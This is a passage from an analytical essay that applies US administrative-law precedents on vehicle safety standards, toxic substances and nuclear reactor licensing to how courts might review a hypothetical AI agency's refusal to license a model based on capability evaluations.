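A fixed test also has drawbacks. If the agency publishes the tasks, developers can train their models on them. If someone writes better scaffolding a month later, the official test will miss abilities that users can now draw out. The test could then be perfectly repeatable but measure danger poorly. *Chrysler* does not resolve this problem, because once the judges had found the dummy too variable, they declined to decide whether it predicted injuries to people.

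The objectivity requirement came from the 1966 statute, so it would not automatically bind an AI agency. The developer in the example denial, whose statute refers only to "unreasonable risk", would have to argue that an unrepeatable test is arbitrary under the APA. It could borrow the court's point that a manufacturer needs some assurance that the agency's test will match its own. If Congress copied "objective terms" into an AI statute, the agency could not defend a poorly specified evaluation by calling it the best available.

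### Truck brakes and a road that keeps changing

Six years later, the Ninth Circuit rejected a test that met the *Chrysler* definition. *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) concerned Standard 121, which required trucks with air brakes to stop within set distances without leaving their lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA first proposed a limit of 217 feet for a stop from 60 mph, and had relaxed it to 293 feet by 1976. To comply, most manufacturers needed stronger front brakes and a small computer on each axle to keep the wheels from locking.

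NHTSA tested trucks on surfaces with a specified grip, or "skid number", of 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The truck industry objected that a road's skid number changes over time and with use. The judges still found the test objective, because identical conditions would produce identical results, however hard those conditions were to create. But they found it impracticable because a manufacturer could not be sure that its track matched the agency's, so it would have to test on a slicker road and build better brakes than the law required.

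The agency answered that it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court replied that such "informal assurances are not enough" and that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could rely on.

AI developers could be in the same position. A test that uses live websites or current software packages changes whenever they do, and a developer that can't reproduce the agency's set-up would have to aim well below the limit. The upper end of METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol, under its standard rule, was about three and a half times the central estimate. If that ratio were typical, a developer that wanted the whole range below 24 hours would have to aim for a central estimate of about seven hours. An agency that means to allow a margin should put it in the regulation.

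The other half of *Paccar* concerned how the brakes performed on the road. In a spot check of its trailers, one trucking company found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned, and General Motors found 59% not working in another check. Greyhound disconnected the devices on its new buses. When an antilock system failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck jackknife or pull to one side. NHTSA admitted it had done no compliance testing in the year after the standard took effect, and its reliability evidence included tests of only three tractor-trailers.

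The Ninth Circuit struck down the 60 mph stopping distances until the agency had better evidence that the equipment was safe in use. Levin (1978), writing to a trailer company on NHTSA's behalf in *FMVSS Interpretation*, explained that the rest of the standard largely survived. By the same reasoning, if an AI agency requires developers to install monitoring software as a licence condition and then receives reports that the software often fails, it can't defend the condition with laboratory results alone.

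### The airbag option that nobody considered

The courts decided *Chrysler* and much of *Paccar* based on Congress's requirement that standards be practicable and objective. The Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983) under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test, so that case applies more easily to AI licensing.

By then NHTSA had issued about 60 rulemaking notices on Standard 208. A version adopted in 1977 let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. The agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. But by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said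 it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. It revoked the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion, and insurers sued.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had erred on airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. NHTSA had not discussed that option at all. Industry lawyers offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the agency had not given those reasons itself.

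The Court added that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative. NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing standard already allowed them and NHTSA had already found that they worked. By the same reasoning, the example agency would find it hard to defend ignoring monitoring or a limited release if it had already licensed other models on such conditions. It could more easily leave out a safeguard that nobody had tried.

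The justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. The majority accepted that available data often do not settle a question and that an agency may act on "serious uncertainties if supported by the record and reasonably explained". But the agency may not simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and, in general, why it is acting before looking for more.

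Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted them because the owners were not typical and the cars would not start unless the belts were fastened. The Supreme Court left that judgment to the agency, since deciding how far a field study generalises takes expertise, but it faulted the agency for overlooking inertia. A driver must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who wore belts only occasionally might well wear them more. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

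A court that followed *State Farm* would probably let an AI agency decide how far results on software tasks carry over to other kinds of work. It would expect the agency to admit in a refusal letter that the estimates conflict and to explain why it did not order another round of tests first. The example denial letter includes neither the admission nor the explanation.

### How small a gap can sink a rule

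*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) suggests that an agency can lose over a much narrower omission. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered 23 states to cut pollution that drifts into neighbouring states. It set the required cuts by finding the point beyond which each extra dollar spent would reduce pollution much less. Courts then blocked a preliminary step in 12 of the states, and the agency suspended the plan there. Ohio, which remained covered, argued that EPA had never explained whether its calculation would hold for a smaller group of states.

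The justices voted 5–4 to halt enforcement against the challengers while the case continued, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Their test was whether the plan was "reasonable and reasonably explained", as quoted in Haynes Boone's *Ohio v. EPA*. EPA had written that the plan would continue however many states remained, but it had not explained why the same cuts would still be cost-effective. Justice Gorsuch wrote that there may have been an explanation, but "it does not appear in the final rule", as quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024).

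Justice Barrett replied in dissent that EPA had used national data for each industry, so the number of states arguably made no difference to the calculation. She also thought that nobody had clearly raised the objection during the comment period. *Every Court Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online Forum, agrees with her on the second point. It also points out that the majority never found the calculation wrong. Ohio's lawyer had conceded that a new calculation might produce the same threshold, or a higher one.

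The essay warns that challengers could use the decision against almost any rule with several parts, by asking whether each part would still make sense if a court removed another. Ten provisions can be combined in more than a thousand ways. The essay recommends reading the decision narrowly, so that an agency may postpone that question as long as it gives a reason.

An AI agency might set its capability limit on the assumption that developers also monitor their users. If commenters asked whether the limit would still be right without monitoring, the agency would be wise to answer. The ruling was only preliminary and concerned a regulation, but lawyers would surely try the same argument against a licence refusal. They could fill an application with objections, hoping staff would leave one unanswered.

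### Did losing in court change what the agency did?

Some scholars think this kind of review does lasting damage by making agencies slow to write rules or leading them to avoid rulemaking. This claim is called "ossification", and NHTSA is its best-known example. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst set out the case in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), a history of the agency's first two decades. Congress had created NHTSA to force carmakers to adopt better technology. The agency issued standards rapidly in its early years, but by the mid-1970s it was issuing few important new ones and putting more of its effort into recalls.

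Mashaw and Harfst attribute NHTSA's shift from rules to recalls largely to what happened in court. To defend a rule like Standard 208, the agency had to show that its tests were sound and its forecasts reasonable, but to defend a recall it had to show little more than that a part was failing in a significant number of cars. Judges nearly always took its side in recall cases. Mashaw and Harfst think the shift served the public poorly, because few crashes result from the kinds of defect that recalls correct.

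Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for the same effect in statistics. In a 2010 article they analysed rules from many federal agencies, and in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) they studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, which includes the years when courts began to review rules more strictly. They found little sign that agencies issued fewer rules or took much longer over them, as they should have if the thesis held generally. Agencies went on issuing large numbers of rules, most of them reasonably quickly.

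Both findings could be true. A count of rules gives a routine amendment the same weight as an airbag mandate, and it can't include a rule that officials never proposed because they expected to lose. Much of what the Interior Department regulates, such as the use of public land, also attracts less determined opposition than a redesign of every new car. The statistics are good evidence that judicial review has not paralysed rulemaking in general, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the few rules that a wealthy industry will fight.

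A history of one agency can show how officials responded to a defeat in court, but it can't easily separate the courts' effect from that of other events at the time. Under Standard 208, for example, passive protection was due in 1975, and after *State Farm* the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new requirement that phased in from September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief. The courts caused only part of that delay. NHTSA had replaced the dummy specifications by 1973. Then Congress, responding to public anger, banned rules requiring cars that wouldn't start until the occupants buckled up. One Secretary of Transportation suspended the passive-protection requirement in 1976 because he expected public resistance, his successor restored it, and the next administration revoked it. Judicial review in *State Farm* then helped to save the rule.

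The truck case fits Mashaw and Harfst better. After *Paccar*, NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until it adopted a new rule in 1995. But the early devices were unreliable, so some of that wait was probably justified.

An AI licensing agency would look more like NHTSA than the Interior Department, since it would make a small number of technical decisions against companies that can afford to sue. The APA requires it to decide applications, but it could avoid writing detailed test criteria, or choose a number that is easy to defend, such as training compute. It could also license freely and suspend a model after something went wrong, when the evidence would be easier to collect. NHTSA could rely on recalls because a carmaker can find and repair most of its cars. An AI agency could do something similar only for models that run on the developer's own servers.

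## Leaded gasoline, benzene and foam insulation: how much proof of danger courts require

A test can give the same result every time without showing whether a product will hurt anyone. In the 1970s and early 1980s, agencies restricted several substances that scientists suspected of causing disease but could not prove harmful at the levels most people encountered. Courts upheld EPA's restrictions on leaded gasoline but struck down other agencies' restrictions on benzene and foam insulation.

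### Lead and the words "will endanger"

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 because it allowed more efficient engines, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American gasoline contained it. Lead is poisonous in high doses, but people absorbed it from food as well as exhaust fumes, and small children also swallowed flakes of old lead paint, so nobody could say how much harm the fumes did on their own.

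The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency found that lead from cars posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the rules in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A three-judge panel overturned the rules as arbitrary and capricious, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

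The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge Wright, writing for the majority, disagreed, reasoning that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it. He called the statute "precautionary", meaning EPA could act before the harm occurred.

Ethyl, one of the companies, argued that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to set any fixed probability. It treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so an agency may act on a small chance of a grave harm or a larger chance of a milder one. It wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means the agency may act when *p* × *S* exceeds some threshold, where *p* is the probability of the harm and *S* is its severity. A harm ten times as severe then needs only a tenth of the probability. The judges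 did not set the threshold or calculate *p* or *S*.

The judges in the leaded gasoline case relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court acted against a company that was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The court called the theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer "acceptable but unproved". It found this enough to act on because cancer is so serious, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was remote.

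EPA had calculated that the air in parts of large cities could raise an average person's blood lead to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, which it treated as a warning level. In one study, women living 3.7 metres from a highway averaged 23.1 micrograms, while those living at least 38 metres away averaged about 17.5. In another, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and their average rose from about 20 to 37. The companies pointed out that even the prisoners' average had stayed below 40. The court's majority understood this as a complaint that the researchers had ended the experiment before the prisoners were poisoned.

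The majority held that "inconclusive but suggestive" results from many studies could together give EPA a rational basis for acting, even though no single study settled the question. It did not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect, which might have been impossible to obtain. People had been breathing lead at then-current levels for 20 years at most, and researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison. EPA still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The majority added that it might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

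### What the dissenters objected to

Judge Wilkey and two colleagues accepted that lead from different sources could add up, but thought EPA still had to trace a chain of causation from exhaust fumes to dangerous levels in the blood. They thought its evidence was too weak. Every other government department that commented on EPA's first two health reports had criticised them. The White House science office, for example, saw no correlation between lead in the air and lead in the blood at everyday levels.

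EPA had then turned to new studies, several of which became available only weeks before the final rule. One study of children in Newark found no link to traffic in May 1973 but found one by November, after the researchers added more children. The dissenters thought outsiders had no real chance to comment on this work. The majority replied that EPA had made the significant new information available well in advance. An AI agency that replaced a discredited evaluation with a new one just before refusing a licence would face the same objection from the developer.

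Judge MacKinnon, who dissented separately, agreed that the statute was precautionary but wanted the danger to have "a rational, demonstrable basis in fact". He would have sent the rules back for public comment and a better explanation.

Two judges in the majority also disagreed over how closely courts should examine science. Chief Judge Bazelon considered it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence, and preferred that courts insist on good procedure. Judge Leventhal answered that judges must learn enough to recognise an irrational decision. In his view, a judge reviewing the example denial would have to understand why three ways of scoring the same runs produce such different time horizons.

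### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

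OSHA had no direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 ppm. The workers in earlier studies, such as Turkish shoemakers, had been exposed to 150 to 650 ppm. A report on two factories in Ohio found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia and suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 ppm, but older records from one of the factories showed well over 100 ppm. OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, it assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

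Five justices voted to strike down the limit, but no opinion won a majority on every point. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality. The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and he reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit before lowering it. Otherwise it could impose enormous costs, with little benefit, by regulating any of the thousands of suspected carcinogens in American workplaces.

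He wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapours significant and act to reduce it. The second risk is a million times the first, and the plurality left the agency to decide where to draw the line between them. It said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability.

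OSHA could also use cautious assumptions and err on the side of overprotection if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. It could set a limit using imperfect methods, monitor workers exposed to levels below that limit, and lower the limit if the results showed that it was too high.

Industry witnesses had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Justice Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of an insignificant one. OSHA might have won if it had adopted the estimate and explained why the risk was significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate as too low and said it had to choose the most protective level because it could not quantify the benefits.

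Justice Stevens placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Powell did not, but he agreed that OSHA could not use its own policy to make industry prove that a safe level existed. He also thought that the costs had to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote, would have held that Congress had unconstitutionally given OSHA lawmaking power. The "more likely than not" test is often quoted, but it has less authority than a majority holding.

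### Foam insulation and 240 rats

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) calculated a risk but still lost in the Fifth Circuit in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). In 1982 the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. The Commission concluded that the gas posed an "unreasonable risk of injury" from cancer and from irritation of the eyes, nose and throat.

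The Commission based its cancer finding on a study in which 240 rats breathed air averaging 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. The Commission entered this result into a computer model called Global 79, along with measurements from 1,164 insulated homes. It estimated that a person who spent 16 hours a day in such a home for nine years would have an added cancer risk of 0 to 51 in a million.

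The Fifth Circuit found fault with both sets of data. People had complained of health problems in 827 of the 1,164 homes, so these were not average homes, and the Commission did not explain why it had not tested a random sample. The court considered the rat study valid but too small to support an exact prediction on its own, because "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are required."

The court said that 20 more or 20 fewer rats with cancer would have altered the predicted risk "drastically", but gave no calculation. The change would have moved the cancer rate from 43% to about 51% or 35%. That seems small compared with the uncertainty of extrapolating from 14.3 ppm to the 0.08 ppm found in an average insulated home. The court's point about the homes was stronger, because the Commission could have corrected the sample without new science.

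The industry's own evidence was eleven studies covering 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges did not accept this as proof of safety. The Commission's highest estimate implied about half an extra case among 10,000 people, which no study of that size could detect.

The Commission had not said how likely irritation was in an ordinary insulated home. It cited an expert committee's view that somewhat less than 20% of people might react at 0.25 ppm. But the committee had not said how severe the reaction would be, and levels in most homes were much lower. The judges called this finding "worth exactly nothing" for the purpose of review.

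The CPSC asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court had wrongly demanded precise estimates of cancer and that a second animal study, at New York University, closely matched the first. The ban ended when the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, declined to appeal. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he wrote that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the ban's merit. In October the CPSC (1983) announced that it still considered the foam hazardous and would monitor sales and complaints.

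### Why EPA won and the others lost

| | Leaded gasoline | Benzene | Foam insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the statute | Emissions "will endanger" health | "Reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe work | "Unreasonable risk of injury" |
| Support the agency needed | Rational basis | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |
| What the agency claimed | A significant risk, with no single figure | No safe level unless someone proves one | A cancer risk of up to 51 in a million |
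| What it ordered | Phased reduction | Limit cut from 10 to 1 ppm | Ban in homes and schools |
| Outcome | Upheld | Struck down | Struck down |

The statutory wording explains part of the difference. "Will endanger", the phrase in the gasoline case, lets an agency act before it has proof of harm. In the foam case, "unreasonable risk" meant that the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, had to outweigh the burden on manufacturers and consumers. But in the gasoline case EPA had also found a "significant risk of harm", which is close to what the benzene plurality later required. OSHA lost the benzene case partly because it thought it could skip that finding.

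The standard of review also mattered. The D.C. Circuit said the lead rules needed only a rational basis, so it did not need to decide whether substantial evidence supported them. The Fifth Circuit believed that Congress had chosen the substantial-evidence test for consumer products to make courts review rules more closely. If the lead companies had been able to invoke that test, EPA might have lost one of the five votes it needed. An AI statute that required substantial evidence could therefore make refusals harder to defend, even if it defined risk broadly.

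EPA also avoided claiming more precision than its evidence supported. It first claimed that lead in the air became dangerous above a specific concentration, but after heavy criticism it concluded that it could not identify the exact point. It then argued that exhaust added significantly to the lead people already absorbed. It kept 40 micrograms as a warning level for blood, but admitted that this was not a sharp line between health and disease. CPSC, by contrast, put weak data into an exacting model and treated the result as a measure of the risk in an average home.

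The Fifth Circuit also faulted CPSC for failing to quantify the risk of irritation, so an agency can't solve the problem by avoiding numbers. The court wanted an estimate of how likely irritation was, "at least in general terms", at the exposures people actually had. Giving rough figures and stating their limits openly seems safer than giving an exact figure or none.

### The example denial under two burdens of proof

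If a court read "refuse any model that poses an unreasonable risk" as requiring the agency to prove the risk, the developer would rely on *Gulf South*. The letter as written would probably fail, because the agency used one evaluation to predict a danger that the evaluation did not measure, and it reported a score of more than 270 hours from a test that METR does not trust at that length.

To follow EPA's example, the agency would have to assemble evidence besides the time horizon, such as the exploits in the test transcripts, separate tests of hacking ability and reports of criminals misusing similar models. A court that followed *Ethyl* might accept the combined evidence even if each piece was inconclusive. The agency could defend the 24-hour limit as a policy choice to set a cautious warning level, rather than as the point at which models become dangerous.

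The agency might also argue that a catastrophe would be so severe that even a small probability makes the risk unreasonable. *Ethyl* supports this, but without a minimum probability, the argument would justify refusing almost any capable model. The benzene plurality would not let OSHA act on the "mere possibility" that some worker somewhere faced a risk of cancer. The agency would need evidence of a plausible way this model's abilities could lead to the harm, though not proof that the harm would occur.

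A statute could instead require the developer to show that the risk is reasonable, a burden the benzene plurality acknowledged Congress had placed on companies for some toxic substances. The conflicting estimates would then count against the developer, and the agency would no longer have to choose a scoring rule. A court would probably uphold the refusal on the question of proof.

The agency should still be able to say what evidence would be enough. When industry lawyers asked an OSHA official what would prove a level of benzene safe, he replied that OSHA would be very reluctant to accept a theoretical argument. An AI developer that got a similar answer could claim that the agency had turned a licensing scheme into a ban.

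If the statute does not assign the burden of proof, it may fall on whoever is asking for a change. Under the APA's rules for formal hearings, the "proponent" of an order normally bears it. A developer applying for a licence is arguably the proponent, and an agency suspending a licence clearly is. The same doubtful test result might therefore justify keeping a model off the market but not removing one already on sale.

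Congress could also require less proof for milder measures. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA order companies to test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. An AI statute could likewise let a doubtful score trigger more testing but require a stronger finding to refuse approval. Even an order to test needs evidence. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (1987), the Fifth Circuit put on hold a testing rule for the chemical mesityl oxide until EPA gathered more facts, because the agency and the manufacturers disagreed about whether the chemical's use was rising or falling.

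## Nuclear reactors: licences that rest on predictions

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, engineers had very little experience running reactors. Regulators have licensed reactors ever since without a permanent place to put the waste. They relied on forecasts that someone would solve the remaining problems in time. Courts call such forecasts predictive judgments and usually defer to the agency that made them.

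### Permission to build, but not to operate

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors at the time. Its committee of safety advisers gave a report that was "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe, but the Commission granted a construction permit that August. Three labour unions joined the proceeding to oppose it. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, they claimed that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property.

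The Commission licensed reactors in two stages. Before construction, it needed enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk to the public. The company could supply missing technical details later. Before operation, the Commission had to make a firm finding that the final design was safe, and it said it would demand more certainty then. At the first stage, it admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactive material, but it expected research to settle the question before the reactor started.

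The unions argued that Congress required the full safety finding before construction, and a divided D.C. Circuit agreed in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote that the Commission's regulation plainly required less certainty at the first stage. He thought this sensible for such a fast-changing technology, because engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed impossible at the start. The Commission had followed the same procedure for all nine experimental power reactors it had approved, and its congressional oversight committee had never suggested a change.

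Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought Congress wanted the safety question settled before construction. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority answered that the Commission had no authority to consider that spending when deciding whether the reactor could run. The company was building at its own risk. To operate the reactor, it would need a full hazards report, a public report from the safety advisers and a new finding by the Commission, which the unions could challenge in court. Even then, it would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

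### The accident of 1966

The reactor, named Fermi 1, began running at very low power in 1963 and received a licence for higher power in December 1965. In October 1966, while the operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the fuel. The builders had added the plate as a safety feature in case fuel ever melted. The blockage caused two fuel assemblies to partly melt. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. Fermi 1 did not restart until 1970, and its owners decided in 1972 to close it permanently.

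Each side in the Supreme Court could have cited the accident in its support. Justice Douglas had said the Commission was leaving safety to conjecture, and the reactor did fail in a way its designers had not prevented. But the operators were still increasing the power gradually, as the majority had expected, and the reactor was well below full output when the fuel melted.

The accident doesn't show whether the money already spent had influenced the Commission. Such bias is very hard to prove. A court could overturn a licence if the agency wrote that it had considered the company's investment, but no competent agency would write that.

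### A waste store that would never leak

A reactor also produces spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as licensing a reactor, before taking it. NEPA does not forbid the action if the effects are bad.

To avoid repeating the same study of waste for every reactor, the Commission created a single table in 1974, Table S-3, that listed the effects of producing and disposing of a year's fuel. It told its licensing boards, which decided individual applications, to use those figures. In the table, the Commission assumed that no waste would ever escape once workers had sealed it in an underground repository, although no such repository existed.

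By 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, conceded that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain. It expected to bury the waste in beds of salt several hundred metres down. A geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let in water, which could carry radioactive material out. The Commission called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable", but it refused to let licensing boards weigh these doubts in individual cases. The D.C. Circuit struck the table down in 1982 because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any reactor licensing decision.

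All eight justices who took part in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) voted to reverse. Justice O'Connor agreed with the lower court that an agency must take significant environmental risks into account in its decisions. But the Commission had considered the risk of a repository failing when it wrote the rule, and had explained why that risk was too small to change the outcome for any single reactor. It had described how a repository might fail and cited more detailed staff studies. The staff admitted that nobody could rigorously verify risks so far in the future, but they had modelled how contaminated water would flow out of a failed repository and found the consequences small.

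The assumption's limited purpose also helped. Licensing boards used it only to weigh the costs and benefits of individual reactors, while a separate programme dealt with where and how to bury the waste. The Commission had also been cautious elsewhere in the table, assuming, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the repository closed. The Court accepted that this overestimate could balance the optimism about what happened after closure. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because an early escape of gas and a leak thousands of years later would harm different people, and the opinion includes no calculation showing that one offsets the other.

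Finally, Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The ruling is narrower than these phrases suggest, because the environmental group that sued had not challenged the Commission's view that a repository would probably not leak. It argued that the boards should have been free to consider the chance that this view was wrong.

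### A waste store that might never open

In 1984 the Commission predicted that a repository would be available by 2007–2009. In 1990 it changed the date to 2025. By 2010 the government had abandoned its planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the Commission replaced the date with "when necessary". It also concluded that power stations could safely store spent fuel for at least 60 years after their licences expired, up from 30. Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued.

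The D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) and vacated the rule because the Commission had never studied what would happen if no repository opened. In that case the fuel would apparently stay at the power stations permanently. Table S-3 could not substitute for that study because it assumed that a repository would exist. The judges doubted that the government would ever agree on a site, but they did not decide whether the Commission's prediction was reasonable.

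As in the leaded gasoline case, the severity of a harm mattered as well as its probability. The Commission had found that fires in the storage pools were very unlikely, but it had not examined how bad one would be. The judges said that an agency may skip examining the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. A "reasonable assurance" that a repository will open leaves a much larger chance of failure than that.

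The Commission studied only past leaks from storage pools, which it said had done negligible short-term harm to health. The judges replied that this could have been "sheer luck", and that they could infer very little from it about the effects of 30 more years of storage. They also dismissed the argument that inspectors would be "on duty" to prevent leaks. An AI agency would invite the same objections if it approved a more capable model because earlier ones had caused no disaster, or because the developer promised to monitor the new one.

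The judges cited *Baltimore Gas* and accepted that they owed the Commission's technical expertise the greatest deference. But in 2012 they had nothing to defer to, because the Commission had not analysed the possibility that mattered most. In *Baltimore Gas*, decided in 1983, the Commission had analysed how a repository might fail and what would happen next.

The ruling disrupted licensing well beyond the states that had sued. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had relied on the rule in its environmental reviews of new reactors, licence renewals and separate storage sites. In August 2012 it stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rule, and it resumed in 2014, when it adopted a replacement. This time it studied what would happen if the fuel stayed above ground indefinitely, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new rule.

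Operating reactors could keep running, because the APA keeps an existing licence in force while an agency considers a timely application to renew it. If an AI agency based all its decisions on the same assumption, one court ruling could likewise block every new model for two years while older models, which might be less safe, stayed on sale.

### Deciding with poor data

An agency does not always need a study before it makes a prediction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to limit how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company could own in a local market. In 2017 it repealed two of these limits and relaxed a third, predicting that the changes were unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data on minority owners were crude, and it had no data on women. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the FCC to do new empirical research or a thorough theoretical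 analysis.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission studies. The FCC had admitted the gaps in its data and had repeatedly asked the public for better data. An advocacy group had submitted two studies that the group thought contradicted the FCC's conclusion, and the FCC had explained why it interpreted them differently. The nuclear waste case came out differently mainly because NEPA does require an agency to study the consequences of its decision.

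WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holding Emphasizes Importance of Building an Administrative Record* (2021) concluded that people who want to influence an agency must ordinarily supply the data themselves. For AI, the developer would usually have to do this, because it knows its own model best. If a licensing agency asked for results under several scoring rules and the developer sent none, the agency could probably decide using the evidence it had.

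The example agency can't easily rely on *Prometheus*, because its record includes contrary evidence that it ignored in its refusal letter. *Baltimore Gas* also gives it little support. The deference in that case should protect a refusal as much as an approval, but the example agency, unlike the Commission, neither disclosed its doubts nor showed that its assumption made little difference to any one licence.

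In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer more under NEPA as well. The D.C. Circuit had overturned federal approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah because it thought the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, should have looked harder at the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Board's environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages.

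All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to defer substantially to an agency's decisions about the scope of its study, and he repeated the language of *Baltimore Gas* about scientific and predictive judgments. He added that a gap in a report does not justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the gap.

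The states that won in 2012 might have a harder time winning today. But the drilling and refining in *Seven County* were separate projects that the Board did not regulate, whereas the spent fuel came from the reactors that the Commission was licensing. An AI agency could use this distinction to limit what it studies. It would have a good argument for leaving out how a model affects, say, power station construction, but a poor one for leaving out what users might do with the model.

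### Outsiders who want to challenge a licence

In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store spent fuel in west Texas. The state had submitted comments opposing the project. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had asked to join the licensing proceeding as a party, and the Commission had refused. Texas and Fasken both sued in the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled the licence.

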